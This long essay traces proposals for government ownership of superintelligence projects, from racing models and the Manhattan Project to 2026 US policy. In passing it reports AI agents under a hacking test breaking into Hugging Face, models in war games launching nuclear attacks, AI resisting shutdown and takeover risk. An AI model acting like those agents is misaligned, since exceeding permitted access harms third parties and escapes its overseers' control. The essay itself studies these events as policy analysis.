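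More than a decade later, private companies still build the leading American AI systems. They do so openly, inside the United States, and with the military's full knowledge, so none of Tomasik's exceptions explains why the government hasn't taken over. His examples show that the government can run large projects of its own, but not that it will confiscate someone else's. His forecast concerned the long run and could still come true, but noticing these projects has not led the government to seize them as automatically as he and Bostrom supposed.

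Soldiers seem to have found the argument from foreign competition more persuasive. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the US Army's academy at West Point whether the government might try to prevent human-level AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

Eshelman and Derrick (2015) took much the same view of restraint in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the Pentagon's National Defense University. They considered it problematic for a nation to hold back AI research unilaterally. They worried most about an AI that pursues a simple goal by gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch it off. They noted that US Cyber Command was preoccupied with human hackers and paid little explicit attention to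 such an AI.

In 2015 they asked for modest remedies. They wanted a Defense Department working group to deal with industry, study American and allied research and report to officials, and they wanted basic research into expressing ethics in a form that machines could use. They were asking the department to start paying attention to AI, and did not propose that it own any of the technology. They also noted that much less information was available about companies' work than about DARPA's. The two did not speak for the Pentagon, however, and might not have known about a secret programme.

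Tomasik saw some advantages in a race between governments. Two states could negotiate more easily than a dozen private developers, and once they understood the danger, they could impose moratoria on companies. But he also thought hostility between states would distort the AI's purpose. It would be hard to win support for Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity during a cold war, because people would object to counting the enemy's wishes.

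### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry about haste as a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety.

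The last variable is enmity, *e*, also between 0 and 1. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, so it does not mind which team builds a safe AI when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6, team B has 0.4, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, and B can beat it with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to B, while a win by A is worth only 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to B. So B will choose the lower safety level and overtake A.

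If A lowers its safety level to 0.4, its score rises to 0.2. B would now have to lower its own safety level below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth slightly less than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 that it gets by letting A win. B therefore has no reason to overtake A, and 0.4 is the highest safety level at which this is true. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, the highest such level is A's lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity it is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, A can be perfectly safe. B loses in every case, and A takes risks only to keep B from overtaking it.

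The paper's surprising result concerns information. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Solving the two-team case with μ = 1, and assuming that the leader is always as careful as it can afford to be, gives these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
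| Neither capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's has to choose one safety level for every situation, and each cut in safety improves its chances only a little. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a stronger team that expects this has to take more risks too. Most of the added risk comes from teams knowing their own strength. At the lower enmity, also learning the rival's strength reduces the risk, since a team that sees it has a big lead can be more careful. Spying would usually move a race from the second row of the table, where teams know only their own strength, to the third, where they know their rival's too. A race can't return to the first row, where teams know neither, because a team always has some idea of how well its own work is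 going.

More teams make things worse. With full enmity and no information, four teams have a 75% chance of disaster instead of 50%.

### When one of the teams is a state

A government that merged all the companies on its territory would reduce the number of teams, but it might also raise the enmity. If there are five companies with an enmity of 0.25, none of them knows any team's capability, and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 20%. It rises to 50% if two rival governments take over the companies and regard each other's success as no better than a disaster, and falls to zero if one government takes over all five and has no foreign rival. These numbers are invented, but they show why we cannot use the model to settle whether nationalisation would make anyone safer.

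Each team in the model can choose only its own level of safety, but a state can also fund, license, steal from or bomb projects. A government that can confiscate a company's work at the last moment may be willing to let companies race until then. A company that expects this has less reason to try to win and more reason to hide how close it is to succeeding.

A state project's enmity also depends on who controls the project. The engineers may care a lot about avoiding a disaster and little about which country wins. But if the head of state feels differently and the chain of command sets the deadline, the head of state's enmity will determine how the project is run.

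The model's definition of "safe" leaves out most of what people fear about military control. An AI is safe if it does not cause a disaster by accident, and the winner gets full value from it whatever it is used for. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence is therefore a success in the model. The people he would rule are not players, so the model does not count their losses. Shulman and Armstrong did list permanent totalitarianism among the possible results of a national monopoly, but that danger is separate from an accident, and slowing down would not remove it.

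In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a variable for a government regulator. The reader also suspected that teams would need some safety just to make an AI that worked well in the real world. If so, the model exaggerates how much a team loses by being cautious, at least for failures that show up before the AI is powerful.

### Checks and balances among AIs

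A different response was to prevent anyone, whether a state or a company, from holding the only superintelligence. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued for this in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute in 2017. They described civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, machines and institutions that mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They thought it was fairly safe because it has no single goal.

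They agreed with Bostrom that a hard takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but disagreed with his response to it. They argued that if people can control the first AI well enough to give it the right goal, they can also stop it from taking over, and can release its abilities in the form of many AIs that serve different owners and check each other. They saw a single benevolent AI as a dictator at best. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they thought people should ask whether there has to be one ruler, rather than who ought to rule.

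This objection applies to Yudkowsky's private project as much as to a military one. It also avoids having to decide what humanity really wants. But the first builder would have to give away an extremely valuable lead. A philanthropist might do that, but it would defeat the purpose of a defence ministry that had entered the race to get ahead of its enemies.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledged a similar difficulty in their plans for nanotechnology. They wanted rival powers to design a defensive network openly and switch it on at the same time. They conceded that whoever finished first might attack instead, and that even a peaceful country might attack because it feared that another would. They saw "no simple answer" to this. The network would also need an "effective monopoly of force" over anyone who broke its rules, which is the usual definition of a state. They hoped to make it trustworthy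 through open design and mutual monitoring, but argued that none of this could work until computers were far more secure than they were in 2017.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Tomasik, like Shulman and Armstrong, used the Manhattan Project as a comparison, as did people who called for a government AI project after 2024. In that case, scientists brought the idea to the government, which did not seize the work from anyone. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The government moved slowly for three years. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942, General Leslie Groves took command that September, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

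The US government was slow to understand the atomic bomb, but built one in under three years once it tried. It helped that physicists already had a good idea of why a bomb should work. Much of the money went on uranium and plutonium factories that only a government would have paid for. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s also had money, but it had no comparable theory of intelligence and did not produce one. The bomb is therefore a better precedent for a government taking over AI once the method is known and the remaining obstacle is scale than for one taking over earlier.

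Groves kept the work secret by telling people only what they needed for their own jobs. Harry Truman learned almost nothing about the bomb while he was vice president and got a full briefing only after Roosevelt died in April 1945. But Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed information about the design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely copied an American one. The secrecy kept voters and most of their representatives, whom Hibbard wanted to rely on, from knowing about the work, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from learning about it.

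Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building one, but hardly anyone else left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project continued with Japan as its target.

In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on what to do with the atomic bomb. They argued that the United States could not keep its advantage for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The government asked four senior scientists about this, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They replied that they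 could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions.

Szilard then organised a petition to Truman, which he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed on 17 July. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Truman apparently never saw the petition, which had to go through military channels. Groves held it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, then passed it to the War Department.

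The scientists did have access to the government, and those it listened to most closely disagreed with Franck. But the people who built the bomb could not veto its use once it existed, and the chain of command decided which of their opinions reached the president.

The builders of a Friendly AI could, in principle, give it their own scruples, which would still guide it in decisions they had no part in. Szilard had no such option with the bomb, which he could not design to explode only after a fair warning. A government that remembered Szilard would have good reason to inspect the AI's goals before accepting delivery.

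In 1946 Congress took the Manhattan Project away from the Army and gave it to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, but the armed forces remained the main customer and the president still decided when to drop a bomb. The same law largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. A country that joined a leading AI project as a junior partner would need some guarantee against the same treatment.

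### Why the Baruch Plan failed

That year the United States also proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The idea came from a report by a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. The group thought inspectors could not reliably tell peaceful work from military work if every country ran its own plants. It recommended that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous activities, including uranium mining. Any national plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Hibbard's stricter draft regulation, which allowed only a government project to build large learning machines, would simplify inspection in a similar way.

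Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that punishment for violators should be certain, and that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying all atomic weapons first and settling the details of control later. The American order would have left the United States with a monopoly during the transition, while foreign inspectors worked inside the Soviet Union and an authority with a pro-American majority decided what Soviet industry could build. The Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm with only a promise to rely on. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested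 nuclear weapons in the Pacific during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Historians still argue about whether either government seriously wanted an agreement. Even if both had, they would have struggled to agree on which step should come first. With AI, either the leader would have to share its systems before it could be sure that nobody was cheating, or its rivals would have to accept inspectors while the leader kept developing its own systems. The UN commission took six months to reach its vote. The United States had a four-year lead, so it was still well ahead after the delay, but in the kind of AI race that Shulman and Armstrong described, the leader could be only six months ahead.

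## Proposals for a government superintelligence project, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, revived the comparison with the Manhattan Project in June 2024 in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow by 2030.

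He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought a government project was the only sane option. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project.

### What would come under whom

Aschenbrenner expected the leading AI companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He imagined a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, in which the researchers would not necessarily become government employees. The companies would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and a government chain of command would decide how to use the AI.

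He conceded that this was an unusually private arrangement for such a dangerous technology, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a complete one. He also wanted more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, and suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. Once the most dangerous period was over, companies could sell civilian versions, as Boeing went from building bombers to the 707 airliner.

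The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before anyone else's.

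The commission's proposal would give the government control of the funding and the supply chain, but the commission did not say who would own the finished AI or give it orders. A company could take the contract, build the AI and still hold the only copy. Aschenbrenner's plan is closer to government ownership, because the state would direct the people doing the work even if a company paid them.

Other writers thought the government would take control gradually. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a new Manhattan Project is an unrealistic model for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that national security concerns will instead lead the government to add controls over time. On this view, there may be no single point at which the state takes over, which would make it harder for Congress or the public to decide whether it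 should.

### Theft

Aschenbrenner thought the need for security was almost enough by itself to justify a government project. A trained AI is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the AI. He argued that a private company probably could not protect the weights from Chinese intelligence once stealing them became China's top priority. Preventing the theft would take help from American intelligence agencies, guards at the data centres, and strict vetting and constant monitoring of the researchers, who would work in secure rooms and have less freedom to leave.

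*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them. Outsiders can hardly check this, because companies and intelligence agencies publish little of what they know about spies. The same work warns that a national project would also be hard to secure. Spies did steal the design of the bomb from the Manhattan Project.

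In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accepted that a merged project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government expertise to devote to each. But it would be a more tempting target, and foreign agencies might start attacking it earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

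Suppose three companies have comparable AI systems and a foreign agency has a 30% chance of stealing the model weights from each. If the attempts are independent, the agency has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. Merging the companies' work into one project reduces the risk of theft if the agency's chance against that project is below 66%. This may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because the agency could direct all its resources at one target. Forethought concluded that centralising was more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to.

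The government could also protect several companies without merging them, either by providing the security itself or by regulation that requires them to meet a high standard. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that the military already keeps the designs of bombers and submarines secret, although much of their supply chain is private and open. The comparison works best for military applications. If the dangerous secret is the general-purpose model that a company sells to everyone, there is no separate military part to keep secret.

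Under Aschenbrenner's security measures, a researcher with "reduced freedom to leave" might have to keep training an AI for a purpose he had come to think was wrong, whereas Joseph Rotblat could leave Los Alamos when he stopped believing in the project. Yudkowsky had argued in 2002 that training an AI insincerely in this way would do it permanent damage.

### The authority to slow down

A government that led the race could use some of its lead to make the AI safer. Aschenbrenner doubted that competing companies could do this, because some would always be willing to skip precautions. He imagined officials with ambiguous test results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compared such decisions to fighting a war and thought regulators would be too slow to make them. He wasn't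 confident that a government project would handle them competently, but he thought leaving them to startups was closer to relying on luck.

Forethought agreed that merging American companies would reduce the race between them, but expected the benefit to be smaller than it first seems, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits, since rivals have an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A monopoly has less reason to do either.

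The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all the West's computing power should speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which would leave more time for caution later. But China might respond by centralising its own work. Suppose the United States is 12 months from some level of AI and China is 18 months away, a lead of six months. If merging cuts the American time by a quarter, to nine months, and China does nothing, the lead grows to nine months. If China also cuts its time by a quarter, to 13.5 months, the lead shrinks to 4.5 months. A merger might also slow the American project, through bureaucracy, less innovation or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

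Forethought also raised a political difficulty that does not depend on these numbers. If the government justifies the project to Congress and the public as a way to beat China, officials may find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even if they have a longer lead and the authority to slow down.

*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a broader version of this criticism. It draws on securitisation theory, which studies how politicians come to treat an issue as a threat too urgent for ordinary debate. It argues that Aschenbrenner, by describing AI as a contest for national survival, makes cooperation with China look hopeless before anyone has tried it. It also faults him for giving too little thought to a pause. Aschenbrenner did propose that America offer a share of the peaceful benefits to countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects, as the Atoms for Peace programme had done with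 nuclear power. But his plan puts winning before negotiation, the order that the Soviet Union rejected in the Baruch Plan.

His model for cooperation among allies has a similar weakness. He cites the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against other countries without each other's consent. Congress did not know about the agreement when it largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. An ally would be unwise to contribute its best researchers on similar terms.

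Forethought later explored the alternative of a project run jointly by several governments, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). It published the papers as unfinished work and did not plan to develop them further.

### Who should have the power

The argument from democracy is the hardest for advocates of private development to answer. Aschenbrenner pointed out that democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and he expected superintelligence to be the world's most powerful weapon at first. He argued that leaving it to companies would mean accepting unelected "benevolent dictators." He asked readers to imagine Elon Musk, or a nonprofit's board, in command of the nuclear arsenal.

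He also thought that government institutions had a better record than the arrangements AI companies had made to restrain themselves. Courts, elections, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for a long time, while the companies' arrangements, he wrote, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was apparently thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to take him back within five days.

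This is a strong objection to SIAI's 2000 plan, in which a small private team answered to nobody. Yudkowsky answered that worry by saying that a properly built AI would not obey its makers either. Companies now build AI systems to follow instructions from their developers and customers, so his answer no longer avoids the question of who gives the instructions.

Forethought opposed centralisation mainly because it expected a single project to concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply, so the rest of the world would fall further behind it. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can give one project far more attention than each of five. These conditions would make a coup from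 inside the project easier.

A law could limit what a central project may do, or let many companies sell versions of its AI. Forethought considered these protections weaker than competition, because a government that adopts them as policy can also withdraw them. A company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling its best system, but a monopoly loses very little.

Both arguments can be right. Aschenbrenner shows why public authorities should be able to overrule a chief executive, but they can have that power without merging every company into one, just as a state has authority over separate banks. His argument also relies on generals and officials who would refuse an illegal order, so it is less convincing if AI does their jobs.

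Forethought's conclusion also depends on how it weighs the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI against the risk of a dictatorship. It puts the chance of a takeover at less than 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Suppose the two outcomes are equally bad, and a central project would cut the takeover risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship. If the takeover risk is 10%, the project removes two points and adds five, which raises the combined risk, but if it is 50%, the project removes ten points and adds five, which lowers it. Neither figure for the project's effects comes from evidence, and Forethought said it had not modelled the trade-off. It called its verdict very uncertain and thought that how well a project was run mattered more than how many projects there were.

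For this reason, it discussed arrangements between the extremes. In one, which resembles a public utility, a central body could do only the initial training and safety tests, and then have to share a system close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell it. In another, several companies could continue as they are but need a licence from a central body before training a significantly more capable AI.

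### Is a government project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner expected American officials to change their minds about AI as abruptly as they did about Covid in the spring of 2020, when they ignored the virus for weeks and then closed down much of the country and spent trillions of dollars. He expected a frightening demonstration of AI to trigger the change, such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into critical systems by itself. He argued that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so early, while there is time to improve security and bring officials up to date.

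Forethought agreed that the conclusion would follow if only one company could afford to compete, but did not accept that this would happen. It argued that rising costs will reduce the number of competitors, but not necessarily to one. If an AI costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market will each earn $125 billion, enough to cover their costs. A third company would reduce each share to about $83 billion, and all three would lose money.

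A company might also get so far ahead that it effectively becomes the only project. Forethought suggested that regulators could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. The government could also be heavily involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

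At the end of 2026, the period Aschenbrenner predicted had only just begun, so it was too early to say that he was wrong about the date. He was right that the AI industry would preoccupy the president and the intelligence agencies, but by then their attention had not led to a merger.

### Sabotage, and how a rival writes about it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued against a race to build superintelligence from the losing country's point of view. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and the Pentagon. They argued that a rival had two reasons to stop an American project and would be foolish to wait. If the Americans kept control of the AI, they could dominate everyone else, and if they lost control of it, everyone might die.

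"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a state could act against a rival's superintelligence project without invading. It could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with training runs, then attack data centres or power stations through their computers, and finally bomb them. The paper expected the threat of such attacks to deter each great power from racing to build superintelligence, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It said the term already described the world fairly well. A Manhattan Project in the desert, it argued, would make matters worse because rivals could easily see it and tell what it was for.

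The argument that a bid for dominance invites attack by a rival applies whether a company or a government makes the bid. A foreign air force can bomb a company's data centre as easily as a government's. The main difference is that bombing a government site is more plainly an act of war, which might deter the rival or might make the resulting war bigger.

It also assumes that the rival can tell when to act. Satellites can detect large data centres but not a decisive improvement in an algorithm, and nobody has agreed on how much progress would justify an attack. A rival that strikes too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial product, but one that waits for certainty may lose its chance to act if AI research speeds up as much as Shulman and Armstrong feared.

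An article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, is some evidence of how a rival military thinks. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who work at China's National Defense University, published it on 21 January 2025. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the army's first large computer system for war games.

Like Shulman and Armstrong, Rong and Hu thought AGI would matter most by accelerating science and technology. They rejected the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They considered whether AGI might end war by making miscalculation rarer, but concluded that it might well make war more likely. Better predictions could make leaders overconfident. If AGI also favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first, which would make each side more afraid of the other. They told readers to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

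This fits what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a rival to think, though Rong and Hu did not discuss attacking American data centres. Rong and Hu also worried about control. They cited an experiment in which language models playing war games suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and asked whether anyone could supervise an AI more intelligent than its supervisors. They thought that denying AGI the authority to fire weapons would weaken the deterrent, but that granting it would give a machine power over human life. They concluded that AI must remain under human control.

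The newspaper article alone is weak evidence of Chinese policy, and over the following year Chinese military writing turned to more practical subjects, such as procurement and connecting AI to command systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little evidence in 2025 that the Chinese government was directing a race to AGI, though he could not examine its defence sector. Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's goal is AGI, but in January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen team acknowledged that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

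A commission that recommends an American crash programme because China is racing takes a considerable risk, since the programme could persuade China to start racing if it hasn't already. The article shows at least that senior Chinese officers could explain to their colleagues why they should be alarmed.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's recommendation, President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order put the Department of Energy in charge. The department was to link its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, use them to train scientific AI models, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. It had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as fusion, materials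 and biotechnology, and 270 days to show that the platform worked on one of them.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot appropriate money, and this one made the work subject to the funds Congress had provided. In December the department announced more than $320 million for it, less than a thousandth of the $410 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital projects in 2025. The department also signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

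Of these measures, the Genesis Mission comes closest to state ownership, because the government runs the computers and directs the programme. But it is meant to produce tools for scientific research and does not bring the companies' leading models under public control. The Department of Energy is a civilian agency, but it inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission's work, including the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so its scientific and military work have never been clearly separated.

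### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, something close to the frightening demonstration Aschenbrenner described took place. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI also published details of how the agents coordinated during the attack, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

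Supporters of more government authority quickly took up the case. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, and Reuters reported the same week that OpenAI itself was calling for mandatory national safety rules. On the other side, Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) argued in October that warnings of imminent attacks by rogue AI were often based more on science fiction than on the technology. This was a strange claim to make three months after such an attack, although the agents involved were in a hacking test.

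These responses were about regulation, and none demanded that the state own the project. The incident still bears on the argument for ownership because it supports Aschenbrenner's complaint that AI companies lack internal controls. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own test, which would be far too slow in a hard takeoff measured in hours.

It is less clear that a government laboratory would have done better. It would have been testing the same kind of agents, probably with many of the same engineers. The public learned about this attack because the victim was an independent company that was free to announce it, and OpenAI then published its own account. In a classified project, officials might have kept the attack secret. If the US government's AI agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have had little reason to believe it was an accident.

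OpenAI also slowed down without being ordered to. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Aschenbrenner had doubted that companies would do this under competition. But OpenAI's pause was short and followed an embarrassing failure, whereas he was thinking of a three-month delay prompted by ambiguous warning signs, with a rival close behind.

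### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In 2026, the White House negotiated with the companies. Nolan reported that in early August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate the most advanced models. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

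In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor what its models can do and to make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as adding that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

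Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own examiner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has none of the enforcement provisions that Hibbard included in his 2003 draft regulation.

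On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents wherever the law allows. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the new term set no technical standard, although the order also asked for a federal definition within 60 days. In federal usage, "super intelligence" may now refer to an ordinary chatbot, and an agency with the term in its name is not necessarily trying to build an AI far more capable than humans.

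Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. They have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about it. They will also review how companies tell the government about hacks and other failures, and look for better ways to respond, including by using powers agencies already have.

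Trump's announcement gave the Force no budget and no new legal powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force will not be a research laboratory. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton could let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards, which may hand some authority back to the industry. Clayton would know this arrangement from his time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers have a body of this kind, which can fine its members or bar them from the business, but its power comes from a statute and the commission supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave the organisation.

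Clayton's comments do not suggest that he wants to use government authority to slow anyone down. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that many chief executives, meanwhile, were calling for a slowdown. Aschenbrenner had expected the companies to race and a responsible government to restrain them, but in the autumn of 2026 the situation was closer to the reverse. A future president might take another view, but a proposal to put superintelligence under state control has to allow for whichever president is in office.

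Other departments followed. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up a task force to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, protect American technology from foreign states and criminals, and represent the department in its dealings with the Super Intelligence Force. The department made it public on 5 November, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* concludes that the task force's impact remains to be seen. The task force gives prosecutors a larger role in policing AI but does not give the government a stake in any company.

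By late 2026, the US government did not own a superintelligence project, in the sense of either holding the AI or directing the people building it. It ran a modest scientific programme, accepted promises from the companies and told its agencies to coordinate.

Military use was much further along. The Pentagon renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office that autumn, without changing its programmes or its work with industry, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In July the department had awarded Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order to work on a single data platform, more than twice what the Department of Energy had announced for the Genesis Mission the previous December. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as using "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain".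 He reports to Emil Michael, who also helps lead the Force that will advise Trump on how much of this technology the government should control.

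## Chain of command when AI replaces soldiers and staff

A president who wants to seize power illegally cannot do it alone. Officials have to draft the orders, officers have to pass them on, and soldiers have to surround the parliament. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. The chain of command, which exists to transmit the president's orders, therefore also restrains the president. Aschenbrenner relied on this restraint when he argued that the American state was a safer owner of superintelligence than a company. If AI systems replace the officials and soldiers, the restraint depends on what those systems will refuse to do.

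### How much protection refusal gives

Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people, each of whom would comply with probability 0.9, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. Nine people in ten would obey, yet the order usually fails. If one obedient AI does all 20 jobs, the order always goes through. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section's examples.)

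In practice, people do not decide independently. Members of a unit have the same training, hear the same news and watch what the others do. Suppose that half the time the order comes with a convincing excuse and everyone complies, and that the rest of the time each person independently complies with probability 0.8. Each person still complies 90% of the time, but now all 20 comply about 51% of the time.

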